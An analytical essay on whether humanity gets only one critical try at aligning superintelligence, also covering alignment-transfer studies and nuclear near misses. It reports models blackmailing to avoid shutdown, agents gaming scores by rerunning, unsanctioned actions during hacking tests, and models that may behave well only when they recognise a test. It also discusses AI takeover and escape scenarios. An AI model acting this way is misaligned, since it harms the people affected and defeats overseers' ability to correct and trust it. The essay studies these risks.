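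Small satellites give some idea of how much the odds can vary. A former aerospace engineer, commenting on *Irretrievability*, recalled that about half of the early cubesats, tiny satellites often built by students, either never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer credited mainly a few companies that launched many copies of one design, and suppliers that sold parts that had already flown. Each launch was still a single try for the team behind it, but later teams could draw on earlier teams' experience.

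Yudkowsky also argues that good engineers succeed at one-try projects partly by turning down hopeless ones. An aerospace engineer asked to build a contagious virus that reverses ageing would refuse, because nobody has a theory of how the finished virus would work. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand the inside of their systems even less well than biologists understand ageing. This argument supports his pessimism better than the three historical cases, which on their own show only that careful people can fail.

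Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the odds in the discussion of the essay. He guessed that people would have about a two-thirds chance if the only difficulty were getting one critical try right, with the usual over-optimism. But he expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If two tries were independent and each had a two-thirds chance, the chance of succeeding at both would be 4/9, or about 44%.

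With endless tries, people could survive only if the risk shrank quickly. Suppose the chance of failure were 1/2 at the first try, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. The chance of surviving the first *N* tries would be 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, or 1/(*N* + 1), which falls towards zero. If the risk instead began at 10% and halved each time, the chance of surviving the endless series would be about 81%. In general, when the tries are independent, people have a chance of surviving for ever only if the risks add up to a finite total. Kokotajlo expects the series to stop, because he thinks that sufficiently capable and trustworthy AI systems would eventually find an alignment method that worked for all their successors. He still puts the chance of failure under the companies' present plans at 80 or 90%, and gives competition between them as the largest reason.

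### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith ties the timing of a critical try to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position from which an AI system, or a group of them, could disempower humanity if it tried. Until some AI is in that position, people are safe from a takeover whatever the AI wants, because the attempt would fail. After that, their safety depends on what it chooses to do. He distinguishes four cases.

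| Kind of advantage | How people would lose control | Example | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system takes over without help | A system copies and improves itself until nobody can resist it | Yes, by keeping power spread widely enough, and he thinks people should aim for this |
| Coordinated | Several systems take over together | The AI systems that guard against a rogue system join it | Harder, though people could rely less on AI to police AI and could block communication between systems |
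| Correlated, short term | Many systems seize power separately at about the same time | A war breaks out and systems in several countries each take their chance | Harder still, because blocking communication is not enough |
| Correlated, long term | Many systems seize power separately over a longer period | One system escapes and spreads across servers in one country, another does so elsewhere six months later, and people contain neither | Easier than in the short term, because people have time to deal with each escape |

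The most natural way to prevent one AI system from gaining a unilateral advantage is to defend against it with other AI systems, which tends to create a coordinated advantage. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and it may take an army that uses AI to match another that does. No single system could then take over, but all of them together might. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems will probably reach this position eventually if development continues unabated. He sees some ways to delay it, such as security tools that are not agents and technologies that favour defence over attack.

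One plan is to have AI systems keep one another in check. Yudkowsky compares this to adding another set of wings to a heavy aeroplane, because everyone still dies if the plan fails. He also expects superintelligences to strike a bargain that excludes humans. Carlsmith agrees that the plan still leaves a critical try, but thinks that keeping any single system from becoming strong enough to take over would be quite valuable.

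Under his framework, there may also be no clear decisive moment. The probability that a takeover attempt would succeed may rise gradually from one AI system to the next, so that people never notice when the critical try begins. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that people could also lose control before any AI had a decisive advantage, because they might fail to stop a harmful process even when they could. In that case the final failure would be partly political, and people who waited to act until an AI could defeat humanity would be too late.

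### An asteroid, a warming planet and a war

One reader of the 2026 essay asked its supporters to name an extinction threat that people would get more than one try at. Nobody can undo extinction, and the reader argued that if "one try" means only that, the phrase adds nothing to calling a threat deadly.

The reader's first test case was a giant asteroid heading for Earth. One reply called this a case of having one try. Another defined a critical try as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent others, and concluded that the asteroid sets a time limit. A failed deflection mission would not stop anyone from launching a second, so the number of attempts would depend on how fast people could work before the asteroid arrived. A shield close to the Earth would be different, because engineers would learn whether it worked only when the asteroid hit it. The second reply is better, and it matches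 the distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2022 between a deadline and a critical try.

More attempts improve the odds of stopping an asteroid, but they may not improve the odds with superintelligence and could worsen them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that five teams work independently and each has a 70% chance of success. Only one has to succeed to stop the asteroid, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. If the same teams were building superintelligence, the fastest might settle the outcome for everyone, which leaves the chance at 70%. If one team's success did not stop the others, and any failure was fatal, all five would have to succeed, and the chance would be 0.7⁵, or 17%.

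Preventing global warming doesn't depend on a single decisive attempt. If a carbon tax fails to cut emissions enough, governments can try something else, even though much of the warming already under way is hard to reverse. An engineering scheme with permanent effects on the climate could be a critical try, but most climate policies are not. So a harm can be irreversible even when people have more than one chance to prevent it. Likewise, the pessimists could be right that AI is dangerous but wrong that we have only one try, if people handed over power little by little and no single system decided the outcome. How likely that is depends partly on how suddenly AI improves.

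The most awkward example is Yudkowsky's own, because Germany also had only one try in 1940 and its plan worked. As another commenter pointed out, every war gives both sides a single try, so having only one cannot by itself imply failure. The weaker side even has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. A player who wins 40% of individual games will win a best-of-five match only about 32% of the time. An AI that attempted a takeover might also have just one try, since failure would alert its makers.

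Supporters of the essay gave two answers. The first was that an AI with vastly greater abilities would have no more reason to fear having only one attempt than an adult playing one game of chess against a baby. The second was that the AI's failures need not be final. If nobody noticed an attempt, or if copies of the system survived elsewhere, it could try again, whereas people could not try again after a successful takeover. One commenter guessed that AI systems might get between 10 and 1,000 attempts. The danger from repeated attempts depends largely on whether people catch the early ones. A company that caught its AI trying to escape could study it and tighten its controls, and might then face a much easier problem. But another commenter worried that a string of feeble attempts would make people take the danger less seriously while giving later systems useful lessons.

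### First try or last try

Some critics think "last try" would be more accurate than "only one try". They argue that general AI systems already exist and are much too weak to take over the world, so people will have had many attempts at aligning such systems before any becomes strong enough to be dangerous. Earlier AI systems would also have done much of the work of building the one that ended human control, so it would hardly be humanity's own attempt.

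This is correct as a description of AI in general, but Yudkowsky's "first" counts only attempts at the dangerous level. "Last" is accurate only if the attempt fails, since after a success people or their AI systems would build others. Kokotajlo suggests that an attempt can be more or less of a first try, depending on how much it differs from all earlier ones in ways that matter. Launching a rocket into orbit when none has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try, while sending up a new crew in a capsule identical to ten that have flown safely is hardly one.

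On this account, calling superintelligence a "first critical try" combines the claim that failure would be final with the claim that earlier systems would be a poor guide, and the two need separate evidence. The "last try" objection is aimed at the second claim. A critic who thinks each model closely resembles the one before it can accept that some future failure would be final and still expect people to be well prepared.

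### Definition, forecast and novelty

Part of Yudkowsky's claim is true by definition. If an AI permanently took control from everyone, nobody would be in a position to try again. The same is true of any sufficiently complete disaster, whether or not it involves AI.

The forecast is that some AI system, or some group of them, will have a decisive strategic advantage. The three historical cases cannot support it, because they show what happens when a failure is final, but not whether AI failures will be final. The agent incidents of 2026 cannot support it either, since people recovered from them. Carlsmith gives reasons to think that AI systems will collectively gain this advantage if development continues, but also that people could delay it. Someone who expects power to stay widely spread could accept nearly everything in *Irretrievability* and remain fairly calm.

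Projects that allow only one try are old, as Yudkowsky's examples show. In each of them, people outside the project survived the failure and could use its lessons. NASA went on sending probes to Mars, and the Allies went on to defeat Germany. Yudkowsky predicts that a failed superintelligence would leave no survivors. The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, is a partial precedent. Before the test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. The test was a critical try for the whole world in Carlsmith's sense, but the physicists could check their main assumption with a theory they trusted.

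People also already depend on the goodwill of powerful groups. Carlsmith observes that no individual could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but some groups may already have something like a coordinated advantage, at least within a country. In many countries, the army could overthrow the government if it acted together. Citizens rely partly on soldiers' loyalties and partly on the difficulty of organising a coup. It is uncertain whether either protection would carry over to AI systems that can copy themselves and whose aims nobody can reliably inspect.

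Aircraft became safer because people were still around to investigate crashes and learn from them, but an AI with a decisive advantage would take away that chance. This is a relevant difference between AI and aviation, but only for AI systems that gain such an advantage. People could still investigate the failures of weaker systems and try again.

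## How much safe trials can teach about the unsafe one

Both sides accept that the failures of weak AI systems can teach people something about stronger ones. Yudkowsky writes that NASA would have lost the Mars Observer much sooner without its experience with earlier probes. In the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one of his supporters insisted that Yudkowsky had only ever doubted whether people would learn *enough*. The supporter imagined a painter who wonders whether the month's sales will cover the rent, and a friend who replies that selling paintings brings in money. Another reader thought the critics had understood Yudkowsky well enough, and that the two sides disagreed about how much the lessons carry over. This reader added that nothing in the essay could establish that amount for AI.

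Whether safe trials can teach enough depends on how many things can go wrong in the unsafe one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a superintelligence differs in 20 important ways from every system people can safely test, and that each difference has an independent 5% chance of defeating the safety methods. The chance that the methods still work is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each difference has a 1% chance of defeating them, the chance that they still work is about 82%. According to one participant, Yudkowsky thinks a single difference would probably be fatal, while Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, either expects fewer differences that matter or thinks people could survive several of them.

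### The case for learning early

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the critical try, but he expects them to learn a lot first. Researchers can do this without a dangerous system, by building toy versions of alignment failures and practising fixing them, trying to understand the inner workings of present models, and working on open theoretical questions. The essay lists 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky, including that AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity. In the discussion afterwards, Christiano put that risk nearer to 20% than to 99.99%.

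Christiano is more worried about whether anyone will be forced to solve alignment. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. A bridge designer who gets the loads wrong finds out when the bridge fails, whereas an AI company might get no complaints from its customers until it is too late. He therefore thinks that having one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has much less effect on the scientific one.

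Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics and now a researcher at Anthropic, replied with a list that largely matched Christiano's, but he disagreed about the incentives. He thought many commercial uses might depend on solving alignment problems, since nobody could deploy an AI to run a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things. If so, the market would create some of the pressure that Christiano thinks is missing, though only against misbehaviour that customers can see.

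Yudkowsky had given deception as a reason why researchers would not see most problems in advance, since nobody can study the faults that a capable system hides. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception itself beforehand, though they can study the problems it hides only if they solve it. Marks agrees and adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods.

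Christiano also argues that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises, so no single lesson has to carry over from unintelligent systems to highly intelligent ones. Yudkowsky had compared training with natural selection, but Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding. If breeders selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he would expect the resulting people to have both traits across the present range of human ability. If the cleverest of the friendly ones then ran the programme, the traits might hold at much higher levels of ability, though he thinks they would plausibly break down at some level far beyond present humans. This is a concession, because Yudkowsky's argument is about minds at such levels. It leaves open whether people would notice the breakdown in time.

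Marks restated his position in 2026, in the thread under *Irretrievability*. He wrote that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can substantially lower it. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks thinks that Yudkowsky often points out ways such work could be useless but seldom engages with the most plausible reasons for expecting it to help. He would be shocked if he and Yudkowsky agreed on its value.

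### Ten dollars and a billion dollars

Yudkowsky expects lessons from safe trials to transfer poorly, mainly because the trials differ from the real thing in being safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because an intelligent thief would return the ten. He also imagines the philosophers of a Greek city following a boy around to judge whether he would make a good dictator. The boy knows that they are watching and that adults can punish him, but neither will be true once he is dictator. Similarly, an AI system that could not defeat humanity would recognize this if it reasoned correctly, and would then have reason to behave well whatever it wanted.

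Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a system is only pretending to be trustworthy, and that a trustworthy system passes every test. If a pretender also passes every test, no number of passes should change their estimate. But if a pretender slips up in one test out of a hundred, it will get through 200 independent tests only about 13% of the time, so after 200 passes the estimate should fall to about 1.5%. Safe trials are therefore useless only against a nearly flawless pretender, so it matters a lot whether Marks is right that clumsy deception will come first.

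The same calculation supports Yudkowsky's argument about stronger systems. A more capable system that was pretending to be safe would presumably slip up less often, so tests would become less informative as people came to need them more. Tests also tend to resemble one another, so a system that recognizes one as a test may recognize all 200.

Researchers have some advantages over the owner of the billion dollars. They can run an identical copy of an AI system thousands of times, change one detail of the situation and compare the results. They can invent a situation in which the system appears to have the billion within reach. They can also study its inner workings to look for its aims. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about how far that research can go.

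People do entrust billions to fund managers after watching them handle smaller sums. Some of those managers turn out to be thieves, but their clients don't rely on character alone, because auditors may catch a thief and courts can punish one. A manager's record with small sums is a reasonable guide partly because the same auditors and courts remain when the sums grow. An AI system with a decisive strategic advantage would have no comparable checks to fear.

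### Learning in advance before AI

People have learned in advance about dangers that they could not test safely or could test only in part. Chris Olah of Anthropic places two of the cases below, the steam engine and the Apollo programme, between "trivial" and "impossible" on a scale of how hard alignment might be.

| Case | Did people know the governing laws? | How close did earlier tests come? | Could the object respond to being tested? |
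|---|---|---|---|
| Setting fire to the atmosphere, 1940s | Well enough to set an upper limit | Nobody could test it directly | No |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Mostly, with one serious gap | Similar in scale, but with different fuel | No |
| Moon landing, 1969 | Yes | Very close | No |
| Early steam engines, from 1698 | Hardly at all | Usually close, until designs changed | No |
| Superintelligence | Not for how training produces aims | The main point in dispute | Yes, if it understood that it was under test |

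During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might burn the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which might release enough energy to make more of them fuse. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full calculation in 1946. Such a fire can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They did not know the true rate of fusion, so they assumed one about as high as seemed physically possible, and found that the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. They still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

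Eight years later, other American weapons scientists got a simpler question badly wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares the two cases. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They believed that only one of the bomb's two forms of lithium, lithium-6, would add to the explosion. But lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. Fallout caused an uncertain number of deaths and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The United States had already set off a hydrogen device of about 10 megatons in 1952, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, so its success could not reveal a mistake about lithium.

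Nielsen is glad that the physicists got the nitrogen right and the lithium wrong, rather than the reverse. That was partly luck, but the nitrogen calculation also set an upper limit that would hold even if the details were off, whereas the Bravo figure was a best estimate that left out a reaction. An upper limit can still fail if nobody has thought of the process that breaks it, but it is much better to rely on when there is only one try. The equivalent for AI would be a demonstration that no system trained in a certain way could both pass its tests and seek to escape human control. Nobody has a theory of training that would support one, and Yudkowsky himself says that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe, even in principle.

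The Moon landing depended far more on rehearsal. Before July 1969, NASA had landed robot craft that showed the Moon's surface would bear the weight, flown a crewed lunar module in Earth orbit, and flown another to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon. Rehearsals also revealed mistakes by mission controllers. In a simulation shortly before the flight, they called off a landing because of a computer alarm when they should have continued. They then listed the alarms and the right response to each, so when similar alarms went off during the real descent, they knew the astronauts could go on.

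NASA's rehearsals were not always safe, however. In January 1967 three astronauts died when fire broke out in their capsule during a practice countdown. NASA had not classed the exercise as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel, but the cabin was full of pure oxygen. The AI incidents of 2026 were similar in one respect, since the damage came from tests that the companies were running to learn about danger.

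Steam engines are the best example of learning without a theory. Thomas Savery patented his steam pump in 1698, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the beginnings of a theory of heat engines until 1824. Inventors made great progress in between by trial and error, but they often discovered new dangers through accidents. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered wagon in 1769 that, by some accounts, ran into a wall. Earlier steam engines were stationary, so they had given inventors no experience with braking. Richard Trevithick later used higher-pressure steam, and one of his engines exploded at Greenwich in 1803, killing four people. He responded by adding an extra safety valve and a lead plug that would melt if the boiler overheated. A century of low-pressure engines had not prepared anyone for this explosion, but people could recover from it and continue developing steam engines.

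AI research resembles steam power more than the Moon landing. Researchers have methods that work but only partly understand why, and a change of scale or use can bring problems that earlier systems never had. In all the older cases, though, the object being tested, such as nitrogen, could not change its behavior in response to being studied. People have also tested soldiers, spies and employees, who can respond to being tested, and that record is less encouraging than the engineering one.

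### How far alignment training carries over

Good behaviour in safe trials can fail to carry over to the unsafe one even when an AI system isn't pretending, because training may change its behaviour only in situations like those it trained on. Researchers can measure this more easily than pretence, and several groups did so in 2026.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case at Anthropic in which safety training transferred poorly. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. The researchers traced this mainly to the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models that could use tools and act on their own.

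They then tried to repair Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of test, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The obvious repair, training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations, cut the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a training set nearly three times as large brought it to about 1%.

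Some of the training examples looked nothing like the tests. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Training on these examples worked as well as training on the large set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, the rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

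These results support Christiano and Marks on one point, because researchers studied a failure in systems too weak to be catastrophic, found a cause, and learned which remedies spread to new situations. Pessimists can cite the results too, because the direct remedy improved test scores without improving results on separate audits. A company that looked only at the test would have thought it had solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues report that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale to more capable models, though they saw improvements in every Claude model they applied them to, starting with Opus 4.5.

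Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read synthetic documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. A developer who gets this early step right may therefore gain some control over what a model learns from examples, but the examples alone do not determine how the model will behave elsewhere.

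A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether fixes would carry over to larger models. AI agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. They worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

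The best methods beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks and kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, according to Anthropic, they closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, against 20% for ideas from experienced human researchers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score. The researchers did not report any method from those attempts as a success.

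A smaller experiment in the same work is closer to what Christiano hopes will happen. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. An AI can evidently do much of the work of aligning a somewhat stronger one when it has a good measure of success. But the capability gap between Sonnet and Opus was small (156 against 158 on a general index), and the early version had already received some alignment training.

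Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. In such cases their agents would have no benchmark to improve on. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a related worry, that handing alignment research to AI agents could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

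### When a good result has two explanations

Bad behaviour in a test is fairly easy to interpret because, whatever else is uncertain, it shows that the model could behave that way and sometimes did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

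Better behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated. This is a mild form of the problem of the boy and the philosophers. Even a model with no plan to seize power might act differently when it recognises a test, which would make the test a worse guide to how it will behave in use.

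A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to use must also judge what good results prove. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It relies partly on a reassuring precedent, arguing that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The limitations it lists include that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

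METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

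How much a model's safe record shows about a stronger model depends on why the first model is safe. If it is safe because it is too weak to do much harm, its record is little evidence about a stronger model, just as Trevithick could have learned little about high-pressure boilers from the safety of low-pressure ones. If it is safe because its training gave it the right aims, more of the record might apply to a stronger model. According to METR, the present evidence for safety is mostly of a kind that will stop applying as capabilities grow. That supports Yudkowsky's view of how much the good record of today's models shows, but not his view of how much researchers could learn from those models with better methods.

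One such method is to test the auditors. A team can train a model to have a hidden fault and ask colleagues who don't know what it is to find it. Repeated failure shows that their audits are not good enough, while repeated success is some evidence that they would catch a natural fault too. In its risk report, Anthropic draws on related work that used training processes researchers designed adversarially. It judges that these results make severe unknown misalignment "somewhat unlikely", whereas its record with earlier models makes it "unlikely". The extra caution seems right, because a planted fault may not resemble one that arises by itself, and it is hidden only as well as the people who planted it could hide it.

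## What eighty years without nuclear war show

Rival states have had nuclear weapons for decades without fighting a nuclear war, even though nobody can run a safe trial of one. When the weapons were new, many people feared that nuclear war would come quickly unless governments banned the bomb or put it under international control, according to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023). People looking for a reassuring precedent for AI will think of this one early, because a nuclear war might have been too destructive to recover from.

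"We survived nuclear weapons" can mean that no nuclear war has happened since 1945, or that humanity would live through one. People have observed only the first. In 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on a country that had none, and later tests such as Castle Bravo caused deaths, but nobody has seen hundreds of cities burn or learned whether the smoke would ruin harvests far from the fighting. The record is therefore evidence about how likely a large nuclear war has been, but not about whether the harm from one would be limited.

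### Which risks fit the record

The natural year to start counting is 1949, 77 years ago, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and became the second state with nuclear weapons. If the chance of a nuclear war were *p* every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁷.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war in 77 years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
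|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

Going 77 years without nuclear war is about 24 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 5%, which is strong evidence against the higher figure. But it is only twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, although those two yearly risks imply very different chances of war over a century. Suppose someone in 1949 had thought yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 5% equally likely. After 77 years without nuclear war, they should revise those probabilities to about 66%, 33% and 1%. Their estimate of the chance of a nuclear war in the following century would have fallen from 57% to 28%, which is much lower but still high.

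Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, notes that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in modern times, and that even their absence since 1945 could be chance. At that rate, a 77-year gap would occur about one time in five.

Laplace's *rule of succession* is a popular shortcut for estimating the risk of something that has never happened. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives it a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. By this rule, after 77 years without a nuclear war, the chance of one next year is 1/79, or about 1.3%, and the chance of one in the next 77 years is about even.

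This estimate assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, that one year's outcome doesn't affect another's, and that every yearly risk from 0 to 100% was equally likely before any evidence came in. The last assumption is strange, since it implies a 50% chance of war in the first year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more initial weight to risks near 0 and near 100%, and halves the estimate to about 0.6%. With either prior, the estimate depends mostly on the number of peaceful years counted. After 77 such years, Laplace's rule gives 1.3% whether the true risk was 1% or 0.01%.

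The assumption of constant risk is the least realistic. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that the danger rises and falls with relations between states, and that some experts thought it had grown during the Ukraine crisis of 2013–15. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even" (Stigler 2016, *The Danger of False Peril*). If the risk in 1962 was one in three and in every other year only 0.1%, the chance of reaching 2026 without a war was about 62%. A constant risk of 0.6% a year gives the same result, but that rate would be far too high for a calm year and far too low for a crisis like the one in 1962.

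Another way to estimate the risk is to break the path to war into steps, some of which have happened. Baum and colleagues describe a model by the engineer Martin Hellman that does this for crises like the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman estimated from history that an event capable of starting such a crisis occurs in about 6% of years and that a third of these events become crises. He then guessed a 10 to 50% chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. Multiplying these probabilities gives a yearly risk between about 0.02% and 0.5% for this one route to war. The range is wide because nobody has observed the last two steps. The first two estimates are also uncertain, since Hellman found only three possible initiating events, and Baum and colleagues note that history could easily have produced one or five.

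### Four near misses

Baum and colleagues also collected about 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. They did not estimate how close each one came, because experts disagree, as four of the best-documented incidents show.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and planes were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed the events largely from submariners' recollections. When the submarine surfaced at night to charge its batteries, planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, shone searchlights and fired their cannon. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow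 stairs. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the conning tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The evidence for this account is weaker than its detail suggests. None of the men who reported Savitsky's order had witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov did not mention his own part in his only known public account. In a more famous version, Arkhipov refused to permit a launch. Baum and colleagues cite a different version, in which he helped calm Savitsky but the submarine was never close to firing.

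On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow fed into the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, and eight minutes later, according to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was meant to direct a nuclear war, without him on board. In June 1980 a failed computer chip worth 46 cents led NORAD to report 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles showed nothing unusual, and commanders stood their forces down.

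One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. His military assistant told him that 250 missiles were coming, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. Since historians disagree even about the date, they are unlikely to agree on the odds of a disaster.

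The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that the satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked these warnings, judged the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles.

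### Luck or safeguards

The think tank Chatham House concluded in 2014 that the world had been lucky to avoid nuclear war. It credited individuals, often acting against protocol, with preventing disaster on several occasions. In contrast, Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. He rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

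The Petrov case shows how much a judgement of danger can depend on facts about procedure. In 2000 Forden, Podvig and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous". Podvig later gave a calmer account on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a website he runs. He argues that the usual story wrongly assumes the Soviet Union would have fired on warning, as the United States was prepared to do, when Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake. If none had, he says, the General Staff could have issued a preliminary command that readied the missiles, but nobody would have launched them before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. He still praises Petrov, who did not know how things would turn out, and admits that nobody knows what would have happened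 if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

A useful way to weigh an incident is to ask what else would have stopped it if the thing that did had failed. In 1983, if Podvig is right, there were several more human checks, then a rule that a reflection off a cloud could not have satisfied. In 1979 and 1980 there were independent sensors. On B-59 there was a calm colleague and a blocked stairway, which was not a safeguard. The B-59 incident is therefore much better evidence of luck than the false alarms are, provided that Savitsky gave the order.

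Several safeguards can still fail together. If each of three checks misses a false alarm one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if fear makes everyone misread the signal, all three could miss it nearly one time in ten. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, assured him that human safeguards left "no chance" of any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted this, because the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have gone worse during a serious crisis or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test.

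The absence of war also limits how dangerous the incidents can have been. If each of 60 incidents had carried an independent 5% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been only about 5%. At 1% each, it would have been about 55%. A few incidents may have been extremely dangerous, but most can't have been. Someone who judges each near miss separately and gives it a 25% chance of war should notice that, after ten of them, those estimates imply a 94% chance of a war that never happened.

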